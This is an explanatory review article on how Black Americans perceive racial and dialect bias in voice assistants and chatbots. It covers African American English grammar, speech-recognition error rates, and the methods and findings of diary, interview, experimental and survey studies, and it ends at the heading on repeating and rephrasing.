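# How Black Americans perceive bias in chatbots and voice assistants

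## Black Americans, African American English and conversational AI

Conversational AI is software that people talk or write to in ordinary language. It includes voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Since the early 2020s, researchers in linguistics and human-computer interaction have asked Black Americans whether the software gets their words right, whether its answers stereotype them or leave them out, and whether they trust it. Much of what participants describe concerns language, since these systems receive mostly words and voice from their users.

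### African American English

African American English (AAE) is a rule-governed variety of English that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. Its other names include Ebonics, African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and African American Language. *What is African American Language?*, a page from ORAAL, a University of Oregon resource on the variety, notes that these names do not always cover the same speakers. The linguist John Rickford, for example, uses "AAVE" only for the nonstandard forms of casual conversation and "African American English" for the full range, up to standard varieties. Other definitions that ORAAL collects include any speech that listeners can identify as African American.

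The best-known feature of African American English is habitual "be". "She be working" means that she usually works, whether or not she is working at this moment. Rickford's *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* contrasts "He runnin" (he is running now) with "He be runnin" (he usually runs). According to UMass Amherst, people who speak only mainstream English generally take "He be reading" to mean "He is reading".

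A 1998 experiment by Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student, showed that children who speak African American English (AAE) use "be" to mark habitual actions by age five or six. According to Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'*, Jackson showed children one picture of Sesame Street's Elmo eating cookies and another of Cookie Monster sick in bed without any cookies. When she asked "Who be eating cookies?", the AAE speakers pointed to Cookie Monster, who habitually eats them, and the other children pointed to Elmo. When she asked "Who is eating cookies?", the AAE speakers pointed to Elmo, which showed that they knew both grammars.

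Other features are just as regular:

- Speakers can drop "is" or "are", as in "She fun". They do not drop the verb everywhere, though: "I'm" and "it's" almost always keep it, according to APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on the variety.
- "Done" before a verb marks a completed event. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, give the example "I done lost my wallet", meaning "I have lost my wallet".
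- A stressed "been", which linguists write BIN, places something in the distant past. "Sue BIN singing" means that she started long ago and is still singing. Ordinary spelling has no mark for the stress, so a transcript can get every word right and still lose the meaning.
- Some consonant clusters at the ends of words lose their last sound, so that "accept" comes out as "accep". "Ten" and "tin" sound the same.

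AAE shares some features with other varieties of American English. Multiple negation ("I don't never have no problems"), for example, occurs in vernacular English across the United States, and ORAAL lists it as no different in AAE. AAE differs mostly in how it marks when and how often things happen, and these markers are also what a listener or machine used to mainstream English is most likely to misunderstand.

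AAE varies by region, age and class. APiCS Online notes that it may share patterns with Louisiana Creole in southwest Louisiana, and with the speech of the surrounding region in Appalachia. In Language Jones' *A Look at Regional Variation in African American English Accents*, a linguist reports that accents differ from city to city even among highly educated people reading standard English aloud. Walt Wolfram's study of Detroit in the 1960s, summarised by ORAAL, found that adolescents departed further from mainstream norms than adults did, and that class was the strongest correlate of variation.

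The same person also speaks differently in different settings. ORAAL describes a Black teenager, known in the literature as Foxy Boston, who used more AAE features with a Black interviewer than with a white one. Linguists call this style-shifting, but most people call it code-switching, which here means moving from AAE towards mainstream English to suit the listener. All speakers of all languages make similar adjustments. People also speak more slowly and clearly to machines than to other people, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). So when Black users report changing how they talk to an assistant, the change of dialect and how it feels need explaining more than the fact that they adjust.

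### Race and dialect

Some Black Americans speak a variety close to mainstream white English, and some people who are not Black use AAE features. According to ORAAL, the variety is a continuum, which makes the number of speakers hard to estimate. Race and dialect are therefore separate possible grounds for bias. A speech recogniser that fails on habitual "be" will fail for anyone who uses that form, but this will not affect Black users who never use it. A chatbot that gives stereotyped answers when a user mentions being Black can do so even when the user writes in standard English.

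Accent makes it harder to say who speaks African American English (AAE). A Black professional whose grammar is mainstream may still have a voice that listeners identify as Black, and whether that counts as "speaking AAE" depends on the definition. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), a diary study of voice technology, adopted a definition of AAVE as any language that African Americans speak. Under that definition every Black participant speaks the dialect, so the study cannot separate trouble that comes with race from trouble that comes with grammar or accent. Studies that recruit by race and do not document how participants talk have the same limit, whatever they call the variety.

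### A spoken exchange, step by step

Someone asking a voice assistant to plan around a colleague's schedule might say, "She be working late on Mondays." The assistant would usually process this request in three stages.

The first is automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns sound into text. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, typically one every hundredth of a second, and computes the acoustic features of each. A neural network trained on transcribed recordings then produces the letters or word pieces that best fit the whole sequence. Jurafsky and Martin note that speech is easier to recognise when the speaker uses the variety in the training data, and that regional and ethnic dialects can be quite difficult for a system trained only on standard speech. Both pronunciation and grammar can cause errors. For example, if "she be working" is rare in the training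 data, the system is less likely to output it than a more common phrase. Names can also cause errors, particularly if they are rare in the training data.

Next, a language model receives the transcript and writes a reply. It has no access to the recording, so anything the recogniser lost is gone. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice test. The answer to a question about a mountie at a subway should have been Toronto, but the software transcribed "mountie" as "Amante", which removed the only clue to Canada, and the answer came out as New York City. The model can also misread an accurate transcript. "She be working late" means that she usually works late, but if the model takes it as "She is working late", as many people would, any plan based on it will be wrong.

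Finally, text-to-speech software reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice, which has its own accent. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) describes research in which users of two commercial voice generators felt that the products did not represent people who speak like them.

Users hear only the final answer, so they can't tell from a wrong answer whether the error was in the transcript or in the language model's interpretation of it. A report that "it didn't understand me" can refer to either.

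Most deployed systems still use the three-stage chain, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogue, but some now use a single model that takes in audio and answers in speech. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, offers both designs and advises developers to test recognition across accents and names.

A speaker's voice can affect the answers of a model that takes in audio directly. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues tested this for gender in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026). They gave eight audio models matched recordings of men and women saying the same words and asked which of two occupations or adjectives suited the speaker. For Google's Gemini Pro 2.5, the most biased of the eight, the odds of choosing a stereotypically male occupation were about 1.9 times as high for a male voice as for a female one. When the researchers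 supplied the same words as text, with a man's or woman's name in front, the ratio fell to about 1.3. Models that could barely tell men's voices from women's showed almost no bias.

Voices also carry cues to ethnicity, so audio models could respond to race in the same way, but Holtermann and colleagues did not test this. Billa's work gives some reason to doubt that every audio model would. Billa compared several with two-stage pipelines, in which a speech recogniser passes its transcript to the same language model that the audio model is built on. One audio model, Ultravox, gave nearly the same answers as its pipeline when sorting news stories by topic, including the wrong answers. Billa also found something close to a written transcript inside Ultravox and another model, and erasing it made them perform worse. When the words are enough for a task, such a model in effect transcribes the speech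 and then processes the text with a language model. However, Billa used synthetic voices for those tasks and did not test AAE.

### Word error rate

Engineers score the first stage by word error rate (WER), which compares the software's transcript with what the person actually said. The course notes *Module 1* distinguish three kinds of error: a substitution (one word replaced by another), a deletion (a spoken word missing from the transcript) and an insertion (an extra word that nobody spoke). Then

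WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

In the sentence above, the speaker says "She be working late on Mondays", which is six words, and the transcript reads "She working late on Monday". "Be" is missing (one deletion), "Monday" has replaced "Mondays" (one substitution), and no words were inserted. The WER is 2/6, or 33%.

WER counts both errors equally and does not measure how they change the sentence's meaning. "She working late on Monday" is grammatical in AAE, but it means that she is working late this Monday. The transcript has turned a habit into a single event, so an assistant that used it to set a reminder would set it once instead of every week. If the software had written "She is working late on Monday", the WER would still be 33%, with two substitutions, and the transcript would look more polished but be just as wrong. A transcript can also miss several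 small words without changing the meaning.

Jurafsky and Martin give rough word error rates for speech recognition in 2023–24 of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks and 16.2% for interviews with speakers of African American English, though conversation is harder to transcribe than reading aloud in any dialect.

### A typed exchange

Typing removes the first and last stages, because the user's words go to the language model as written and the reply comes back as text. Typed text doesn't carry the user's accent, but it can still show dialect through grammar, vocabulary and spelling.

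How well models handle African American English (AAE) depends partly on the task. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, asked models released in 2025 to find five grammatical features, including habitual "be", in 100 excerpts from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best model, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that works through intermediate reasoning before answering, scored 0.91, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini scored at most 0.65. When continuing the conversations, all the models used less AAE than the human speakers had, and the model that was best at detecting AAE used the least. A chatbot may therefore process a message in AAE correctly and still answer in mainstream English. Whether users would want it to answer differently is a separate question.

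Names can matter even before a model answers, because writing tools flag or "correct" words they do not recognise. In *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), Black interviewees said that such tools failed to recognise names common in their communities. A name can also affect the model's answer, as Holtermann and colleagues showed in the text half of their gender experiment.

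A stated race is the most direct cue. Dunlap and McCoy told three models to speak as an African American from a particular city and tell their life story. The researchers read ten of each model's stories and found recurring themes of poverty, violent neighbourhoods and escape through basketball or the military, alongside some pride in Black history. The result is only suggestive. The researchers didn't ask for stories from characters of other races, so it is unclear how much of the hardship came from the term "African American" and how much from the request for a life story. The race also belonged to an invented character, and a user who mentions being Black while asking for advice might get a different response.

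The cues a system receives about a user's race therefore depend on whether the user types or speaks. A Black woman who writes mainstream English gives a chatbot little sign of her race until she types her name or says that she is Black. If she asks the same question aloud, her accent may cause transcription errors, or the model may receive it directly in the audio.

### Research on Black users' own accounts

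For some years, researchers studied conversational AI mainly by counting its errors. Research that asked Black users about their experiences began in earnest around 2021, when Mengesha and colleagues wrote that no study had yet explored how failures of automatic speech recognition (ASR) affect the people who experience them. In 2025, Basoah and colleagues cited five earlier works on African American users of language technology, but wrote that studies of how people perceive their daily interactions with it "have only just begun". In 2026, Liang and Wassink found that few studies of ASR bias look at how it affects people.

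The sample sizes support researchers' claims of a gap in the literature, though researchers have an interest in stressing a gap that their own work fills. Mengesha and colleagues followed 30 people, and Basoah and colleagues interviewed 13. Liang and Wassink surveyed 215 people in four parts of the country, but their survey covers several dialect communities. The 86 people in its Atlanta group were mostly Black.

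## What perceived bias is and how researchers ask about it

Perceived bias is a user's judgement that a system treats them, or people like them, worse or differently because of race or dialect. Measured bias is a difference in how a system behaves towards different groups, which researchers find through controlled tests such as playing it comparable recordings of Black and white speakers. Either can exist without the other, because a user can be wrong about why an assistant failed, and researchers can find a gap that no user has noticed.

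A complaint counts as perceived bias only if the user thinks race or dialect is the cause. In the diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, nine of the 30 participants met this definition because they put errors down to technology that could not handle accents or slang. Two said only that the technology had not heard them correctly, so their complaints do not count. Users who blame themselves can still perceive bias. Someone who thinks "it can't follow my accent, and that's my fault" sees dialect as the cause, but someone who thinks they spoke too fast does not. Mengesha and colleagues put five participants in a category that covers both explanations, "the way I spoke or misspoke (including too fast)".

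General dislike of AI is not perceived bias, because people of any race could share it. For example, one participant in *Promise or Peril?*, a study of Black adults' views on AI in health (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026), would want any surgery done "the regular way", without AI.

People can also believe that a system is biased without having experienced the bias themselves. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports interviews with gender-diverse users of ChatGPT, some of whom knew of biased answers only from friends or Reddit. Another had expected bias from the start because the models learn from biased data. Black users also describe bias that they have heard about from others or expect. In Basoah and colleagues' interviews about writing tools, one woman described a colleague's discomfort with using AAE in ChatGPT. She also said that she would not use ChatGPT to plan a lesson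 on Black history because she expected it to overlook Black people.

Such expectations matter, particularly when they stop people from using a tool, but they are not evidence of what the tool did. Second-hand reports also make encounters hard to count. If 100 people have read the same post about an offensive answer, researchers may hear about that one answer 100 times.

### Hard cases

Suppose a voice assistant mishears everyone at a noisy party. A Black guest perceives bias if they attribute the error to their accent, but not if they attribute it to the noise, even if a test would show that the assistant failed all the guests equally. Similarly, Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge in their study that assistants may dial the wrong contact just as often for people who do not speak AAE. They could not check this because they followed only Black users.

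A flattering stereotype is harder to classify because the user may not feel badly treated. Suppose a chatbot learns that a user is Black and remarks that they must be a great dancer. The remark counts as perceived bias if the user thinks race prompted it, even if they enjoy it, because the definition covers being treated "worse or differently". A survey with questions only about unfair treatment would miss the users who enjoyed the remark.

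Perceived bias includes only what the user notices. A Black user who gets less ambitious career advice from a chatbot than a white user who asked the same question may not notice, because neither sees the other's answer. People often use voice assistants around others, so they have more chances to compare results. One Atlanta respondent told Liang and Wassink that people nearby who were not people of colour had no trouble with the technology. Most people are alone when they type to a chatbot, so interviews probably miss more of the bias in chatbots than in voice assistants.

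### Attributional ambiguity

Users often cannot tell whether bad treatment is due to their race or to something else, a problem called attributional ambiguity. A shop clerk who asks a Black customer to repeat an order may be prejudiced or may be hard of hearing, but the customer can at least look for clues in the clerk's face and tone. A voice assistant says "I didn't quite get that" in the same voice whether it failed because of the user's accent or a bad microphone.

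Users can narrow down the cause by trying again in a different way. One of Mengesha and colleagues' participants reported that she got different results when she did not speak in her dialect. Her race had not changed, which suggests that her speech made the difference. Dialect may not be the specific cause, though, because people who switch towards mainstream English for a machine may also slow down and speak more clearly.

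Ambiguity may also affect how people feel about a failure. Barnini Bhattacharyya and Jennifer Berdahl found that women of colour at work tended to feel shame and blame themselves after ambiguous slights, such as when colleagues overlooked them, but felt anger after clearer ones, such as when colleagues confused them with someone else. Liang and Wassink suggest that speech recognition failures have similar effects. Some of their respondents blamed themselves while also saying that the technology was not made for them. But the survey did not compare ambiguous failures with clear ones, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

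"I don't know" may be the most accurate answer to a question about bias. In an interview, people can say so and explain why. When researchers use a survey to ask whether people agree or disagree that race was the cause, they push people to decide.

### Diaries, interviews and technology probes

Most studies of AI and Black communities do not ask Black people for their views. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers published between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 52 evaluated models and only 14 engaged Black communities directly. Four of those 14 set out to learn what people needed, for example by interviewing them. The review covered only generative AI and only computing venues, so it leaves out most work on older voice assistants.

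In a diary study, participants record events soon after they happen, so they rely less on memory. Mengesha and colleagues ran a two-week diary study. Participants first described how voice technology usually worked for them, then spent five days logging at least three uses of it, with one-minute videos about how satisfied they were. Later they described a bad experience, re-created it on camera and carried out an assigned task, such as dictating an email. The study produced 240 video transcripts and 640 written answers to open questions. A diary records the device, the task and the reaction together. It also makes people pay more attention to failures than they usually would, especially when researchers ask for bad experiences.

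Semi-structured interviews rely on memory but give people more room to explain. The interviewer works from a list of topics and can ask follow-up questions, such as what a participant meant by "it doesn't get me", or whether the participant saw something happen or heard about it. Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 speakers of AAE this way for *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities*. Interviewers are likely to hear mainly about memorable incidents, and they usually cannot check what the system did.

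The number of interviews needed to hear a view depends on how rare it is. If 10% of people hold a view, the chance that none of 13 randomly chosen people holds it is 0.9^13, or about 25%. The chance of hearing it at least once is therefore about 75% in 13 interviews, and about 96% in 30. This assumes that people who hold the view mention it and that researchers choose participants at random, but these studies do not choose them at random.

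Hearing a view once is also weak evidence of how common it is. If one of 13 randomly chosen people holds it, the share of the population that holds it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 36%.

A technology probe is a working or mock tool that researchers give participants to study how they react while using it. Researchers often ask participants to think aloud, which means saying what is on their mind as they go. Basoah and colleagues combined a probe with their 13 interviews. Participants spent three minutes in Google Docs writing gossip as if texting a best friend, then discussed the software's corrections. Next, the interviewer pasted the text into ChatGPT, told it to add ten sentences in the same tone and vernacular, and asked the participant what they thought of the result.

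This method lets the researcher see the same output as the participant, which an interview alone does not. But the researchers decide what the participant sees. ChatGPT imitated these participants' language because the interviewer had told it to. The participants' reactions show how they judged an imitation, but not how often ChatGPT would imitate them in ordinary use.

### Design workshops and focus groups

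In design workshops, people plan or criticise a system that may not exist yet. For *Designing Chatbots with Black Americans with Chronic Conditions* (2022), Kim, Muhic and colleagues met 18 participants in individual video calls. Each participant designed a chatbot for the COVID-19 pandemic and wrote an imaginary conversation with it. To avoid steering participants, the researchers gave the chatbot they tried beforehand no profile picture and the plain name "Survey Bot", and told them to assume that their own chatbot could do anything. But the researchers also offered six scenarios to choose from, based on the first five interviews, and one was a lack of trust in the medical system. A design about trust might therefore reflect the participant's own priorities or the scenarios offered.

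Parker and colleagues held workshops with four to six people in each session. Participants learned about health equity and machine learning and discussed how bias can enter AI. At a later session they saw a summary of their own survey answers and marked what encouraged, concerned, surprised or confused them. Such workshops help people form views on a subject they may not have considered before, but they also partly shape those views. The teaching did not simply dictate what participants thought, though, since one still believed that AI might diagnose better than a doctor after discussing how poor data can bias it.

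Focus groups rely on discussion too, but participants usually react to something rather than design it. In *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024), Black employees of a large IT company compared samples of a synthetic voice with recordings of the actress whose voice it was based on. They then helped interpret puzzling results from an earlier experiment. Focus groups can show where people disagree and how they argue. But participants hear each other's answers, so those answers are not independent, and someone with an unpopular view may stay quiet.

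Workshops and focus groups are thus better at revealing what people want or fear than at establishing what has happened to them.

### Experiments and surveys

In a randomized experiment, researchers use chance to decide who gets which treatment, so any differences between the groups beforehand are due to luck. Wenzel and colleagues (2023) ran one with 54 Black and 54 white participants for *Cross-Race Psychological Responses to Failures of Automatic Speech Recognition*. The researchers told participants they were testing a new voice assistant, but a researcher triggered each reply by hand. The assistant got five of 14 requests wrong for half the participants and one of 14 for the rest, no matter how they spoke. Participants then rated the assistant and their own mood, self-consciousness and self-esteem.

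Because the errors followed a script, encountering more of them cannot explain why Black participants reacted more strongly. The effect of more errors on Black participants is therefore fairly clear. The comparison with white participants is harder to interpret, because researchers could not randomly assign race and the groups may have differed in other ways.

The experiment also did not measure perceived bias directly. The mood and self-esteem scales did not mention bias, and a person can feel self-conscious after an error without thinking race was involved. Wenzel and colleagues interpret the reactions as responses to microaggressions, small and often unintended slights that signal that someone's group is lesser or does not belong, because they resemble reactions in earlier research on slights between people. They acknowledge that they did not check whether participants believed the assistant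 was real and that they measured only immediate effects.

Experiments can compare what people say with what they do. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) had 498 speakers of AAE answer difficult questions about two short videos. A simulated chatbot offered suggestions in AAE for one video and in standard English for the other, in varying order. The researchers measured reliance by recording whether participants accepted each suggestion, and asked how much they trusted the chatbot. Everyone tried both versions, so the researchers could compare each person's responses to the two. People might act differently on questions that matter to them.

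A cheaper approach is to have people judge someone else's conversations. *Finding A Voice* (2025) did this with chatbots that used AAE. It estimates that interactive tests cost roughly ten times as much, but warns that an observer may not react as strongly as someone in the conversation.

Only a probability survey can show how common a view is. Researchers select people at random in such a way that everyone in the population has a known chance of being included. They can then calculate a margin of error. For a percentage near 50%, at the usual 95% confidence level, it is

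1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of people. In a subgroup of 95 people, this comes to about 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If half of them say that assistants mishear them, the true figure is probably between 40% and 60%. A comparison between two subgroups of that size has a margin of about 14 points, because both figures are uncertain. These are the margins before any weighting, which adjusts for people who are under-represented in the sample and usually makes the margin wider. Even a large national survey can therefore be imprecise about Black respondents, and its fixed questions leave no room to ask what they meant.

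The formula works only for random samples. The UW Sociolinguistics Lab's *SocioLinx Customer Discovery in Atlanta* (2024), slides on an early stage of Liang and Wassink's project, describes 97 respondents, 95 of them Black. The formula would again give 10 points, but the team found respondents at places such as a conference of Black engineers and Georgia Tech, so a margin of error cannot measure how well they represent Black Atlantans. Parker and colleagues compared their 18 participants' answers with those of a national sample of 11,004 but, for similar reasons, did not test the differences statistically.

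The main studies compare as follows.

| Study | Method | Participants | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Two-week diary | 30 Black adults | Voice technology |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Interviews | 19 AAE speakers | Language technologies |
| Basoah and colleagues (interviews) | Interviews and writing tasks | 13 Black adults | Writing tools, including ChatGPT |
| Kim and colleagues | Interviews and design activity | 18 Black adults with chronic conditions | Health chatbots |
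| Parker and colleagues | Survey and workshops | 18 Black adults, 16 of them in workshops | AI in health |
| Wenzel and colleagues | Randomized experiment | 54 Black and 54 white adults | Staged voice assistant |
| Basoah and colleagues (experiment) | Experiment in which everyone tried both versions | 498 AAE speakers | Simulated chatbot |
| Liang and Wassink | Questionnaire, online or read aloud | 215 people, 86 of them in Atlanta | Speech recognition |

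### From transcripts to themes

Researchers usually analyse interviews by attaching short labels, called codes, to passages and then grouping the codes into themes. In the interview study by Basoah and colleagues, six researchers coded the same two interviews, merged similar codes, and agreed on a codebook, which lists the codes with definitions. Two researchers then coded each interview independently, and the whole team met to revise the codebook as new topics appeared. They derived the themes from the codes and notable quotations, then invited participants to comment on the interpretations.

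Other teams had fewer checks. In the study by Mengesha and colleagues, one researcher read all the answers to a question and created a code for any pattern that appeared at least twice. Liang and Wassink had two people code the answers from each dialect group and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Pairs that scored below 0.80 discussed their differences and coded again. High agreement shows that the coders applied the same rules, but the rules may be wrong. For example, two coders could agree that "it doesn't get me" is about race when the participant meant that the microphone was bad.

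Researchers also try to judge when more data would add little, a point they call saturation. Parker and colleagues concluded that they had reached it by the fifth of six workshops because 84% of their codes had appeared by then, including every code that came up in two or more workshops. Neither fact is strong evidence of saturation. The sixth workshop still supplied 16% of the codes, about the one-sixth share expected if new codes appeared at a steady rate. And any code that comes up in at least two of six workshops must first appear by the fifth.

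### Recruitment, interviewers, wording and payment

How a study recruits participants can determine much of its result. Mengesha and colleagues screened 1,865 people and chose only those who already believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke. This suited a study of how such errors feel, but the sample cannot show how many Black users hold that belief. Parker and colleagues required participants to be interested in racial equity in health. Basoah and colleagues found their interviewees through the lead researcher's social media, group chats and university Slack channels, and 12 of the 13 were under 35. Several studies also required regular use of the technology, which excluded people who had already given up on it.

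The interviewer's race can affect what people say and how they say it. Basoah and colleagues had Black researchers lead their interviews, hoping this would help participants open up. It may also have encouraged participants to write in AAE, much as the teenager known as Foxy Boston used more of it with a Black interviewer. But people may leave things unexplained if they assume the interviewer shares their experience. Basoah and colleagues did not vary the interviewer's race, so the size of any effect is unknown.

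The wording and order of questions can also prompt people to think about race. Basoah and colleagues asked participants to describe Black American culture before asking how well writing tools fitted it, and call this opening a "primer". Mengesha and colleagues asked whether participants had to change how they talked because the technology does not understand people from their racial group, and 15 of 28 agreed. When the researchers asked which personal attributes came to mind after an error, only six of 30 chose race. The two questions measured different things, but the gap suggests that estimates of perceived bias depend heavily on whether the researcher names race as the cause.

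Liang and Wassink began more neutrally, with open questions about devices people had abandoned and their most memorable experiences. Respondents saw a list of problems to tick only later, including that voice technologies do not consider their "cultural/ethnic/racial background". One person in the Atlanta slides had written only that a phone and a speaker often failed to pick up their voice, but also ticked the option about background. The person may have already believed this without thinking to mention it, or the list may have suggested it. In the last main question, Liang and Wassink asked whether people would pay for a service that "helps in undoing bias". This wording takes the bias for granted, but the question came too late to influence the earlier answers.

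Payments ranged from $15 for Wenzel and colleagues' experiment to $150 for the two-week diary, with $50 for Basoah and colleagues' interviews. Paying people makes it easier for those with little spare time or money to take part, but it also gives them a reason to say whatever will get them through the screening. Parker and her co-authors work at Google and recruited from its pool of research volunteers, who may be friendlier to technology companies than other Black adults are.

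## Being misheard by voice assistants and changing one's speech

When a voice assistant mishears someone, it may call the wrong person, play the wrong song or send a message that means the opposite of what they said. Since about 2020, Black Americans have described such errors, mostly with Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant, to researchers. Most say they repeat themselves, and many say they change how they speak.

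### Two weeks of diary entries

Mengesha and colleagues had 30 people keep diaries. All were native English speakers who used voice technology at least a few times a month and already blamed its errors on how they spoke. Most were from in or near seven large cities, and the researchers balanced the group for age, gender, income and education.

When the researchers asked what worked badly, seven participants named sending or dictating messages, and three each named music, emails and people's names. A young man in Chicago said Siri had called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation, and should have said the name aloud before dialling. A woman from New York had to reread and correct a dictated text, and felt she might as well have typed it. Of the 22 people who explained why they were dissatisfied, seven said they ended up doing the task by hand.

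After errors, participants chose their emotions from a list; 23 felt frustrated, 17 bothered, 16 disappointed, 15 angry and 10 anxious. Mengesha and colleagues point out that people report similar emotions after discrimination. Anger and anxiety seem like strong reactions to a failed voice command, but the diary study had no white participants, so it can't show whether these reactions are more common among Black users.

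Most participants blamed the technology for failing to handle how they talked. Besides the nine who said it was not designed for accents or slang, six said it did not understand their speech patterns, and three said it was not programmed for the words, phrases or ethnic names they used. One of them suspected that programmers had entered only common "non-ethnic" names, or that companies did not employ people from enough backgrounds. Four others thought the software had assumed they meant something they did not. Mengesha and colleagues later write that African Americans attribute errors "to their race rather than the system", but this does not fit the participants' answers.

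Only 14 people said whom the technology works better for. Five said white people, five said people without an accent, and smaller numbers mentioned American accents, standard English or precise grammar. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a majority of African Americans think it works best for white or standard English speakers. Fourteen answers from a group selected for its views cannot support that conclusion, but they do show that participants thought about accent and grammar at least as much as race.

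Of the 30 participants, 28 had changed how they talked to get better results. One man said that he talked "real clear" and left out slang. Many disliked doing this, with 20 feeling bothered, 16 frustrated, 12 disappointed, 10 angry and five self-conscious. A young woman in Baltimore said the technology did not feel inclusive when "I have to change how I speak and who I am". Nine of 28 disagreed, eight of them strongly, that they had to change their speech because the technology does not understand people from their racial group.

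### An experiment with scripted errors

The diaries don't show how people would have felt with fewer errors. Wenzel and colleagues tested this in a study where they controlled the errors. They recruited Black and white participants through Craigslist in five cities. The participants' average age was about 26, and all used voice technology at least several times a week.

Each session took place on Zoom, with slides showing participants what to ask for, such as the weather, a restaurant or a timer. The assistant replied in a synthetic voice that sounded like a white American woman. In the high-error version, a request for Lionel Richie's "Hello" brought up Adele's song of the same name, and a request for a 30-second timer set one for 13 seconds. In the other three failures, the assistant replied with a variation on "I didn't understand what you said". In the low-error version, only the request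 for a restaurant failed.

Wenzel and colleagues based the higher error rate, 36% of requests, on an earlier test in which commercial software got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong. But the share of words misheard is not the share of requests that fail, since one missed name can ruin a whole request. The researchers chose the lower rate, 7%, to represent an ideal assistant, better than the ones white Americans normally use. The experiment therefore compares a poor assistant with a very good one, rather than the usual experience of Black users with that of white users.

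The questionnaires afterwards covered 60 emotions and included nine items on self-consciousness, 10 on self-esteem and 16 on collective self-esteem (how people feel about the groups they belong to).

Black participants who encountered more errors were more self-conscious, felt less positive emotion, and had lower individual and collective self-esteem than those who encountered fewer. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 among those who encountered fewer errors. White participants rated it 5.06 with more errors and 4.77 with fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More errors also lowered white participants' individual self-esteem, but by less, and otherwise had little effect on them.

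Black participants in the low-error group gave the highest average rating of all four groups. This is evidence against the idea that Black participants disliked voice assistants to begin with.

Wenzel and colleagues had also predicted more negative emotion, especially anxiety, but they mention only the loss of positive emotion in their summary of the results. The diary participants did report plenty of anger and some anxiety, but they were describing errors that had spoiled real messages and calls, whereas nothing was at stake when a pretend assistant played the wrong song.

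The researchers' script may have made the effects on self-esteem larger than they would be at home. While warning participants about Zoom delays, the researcher said that the assistant "accurately hears everything you say to it". Anyone who believed this had more reason to blame themselves, rather than the microphone, for errors. The researcher also asked participants not to repeat a failed request, so they could not recover from an error by trying again. Both racial groups heard the same instructions, so the script alone cannot explain why they reacted differently. But it could have affected Black participants more if they were already used to being told that their speech was at fault.

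### Whether a machine can commit a microaggression

*Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel et al., 2023) uses a definition of microaggressions by the psychologist Derald Wing Sue and colleagues, which covers verbal, behavioural and environmental slights to people of color, whether or not anyone intends them. Sue developed an idea that goes back to the psychiatrist Chester Pierce, who wrote of "subtle, stunning, often automatic, and non-verbal exchanges which are 'put downs'" (quoted in EdSurge's *Dear Educators, a Balm for Deep Cuts Navigating Racial Microaggressions at School*, 2023).

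A voice assistant has no intentions. The case that it can still commit a microaggression has five premises, which Wenzel and colleagues supply in their review of earlier research and their own results:

1. A microaggression does not require intent.
2. Misunderstanding people, or asking them to repeat themselves, because of how they speak can be a microaggression. It can remind them of stereotypes that their group is less intelligent or communicates badly.
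3. People apply social rules to machines even when they know that machines are not conscious. In one earlier experiment, for example, they rated computer tutors with male voices as more competent than tutors with female voices.
4. Voice assistants misunderstand Black speakers more often than white speakers.
5. Black users react to an assistant's errors much as people react to microaggressions from other people, and white users do not.

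If all five are true, the argument goes, an assistant's errors can be microaggressions too.

One objection is that a voice assistant has no opinion of Black people to reveal, whereas a clerk who asks a Black customer to repeat an order may mean no offence and still hold a low one. The best reply is that Sue also locates bias in the policies and structures of institutions, so on this view the company commits the slight through the assistant. The company decides whose speech to collect and how many errors to accept before selling its product, and those decisions can show how much it cares about different customers.

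Wenzel and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by focusing on the harm to the person rather than the nature of the act. But harm alone is too broad a test, since a fair but disappointing exam result can also lower someone's self-esteem. An error is a microaggression only if it harms someone as a member of a group, and the researchers did not ask participants in the experiment whether they connected the errors with race.

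The third premise also needs care, because people's reactions depend on who commits the slight. In *Is It Because I'm Black?*, Hayes, Carter and Sbrocco showed African Americans a video of an experimenter slighting a Black participant. Viewers found the exchange more offensive when a white or Hispanic actor played the experimenter than when a Black actor did. Wenzel and colleagues used an assistant with a white-sounding voice, so their results may not hold for other voices. They suggest varying the assistant's apparent race in a future experiment.

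The scripted assistant made the same errors for everyone, so it was not biased in the measured sense. If its errors were still microaggressions, as the fifth premise implies, an assistant that treated all users equally would commit one whenever it failed a Black user in this way. Some people will conclude that this stretches the concept too far. Whatever the best name for the reaction, it suggests that equal error rates would not make errors equally unpleasant. A clerk who asks every customer to repeat their order will also upset some more than others, particularly those who have heard the same request all their lives.

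How an assistant words its apology may also matter. Wenzel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded better when an assistant said it seemed to have made a mistake than when it said "Sorry, I didn't get that", which doesn't make clear whose fault it was. The experiment did not examine race, but the clearer wording would be easy to try for users who tend to blame themselves.

### Repeating, rephrasing and giving up

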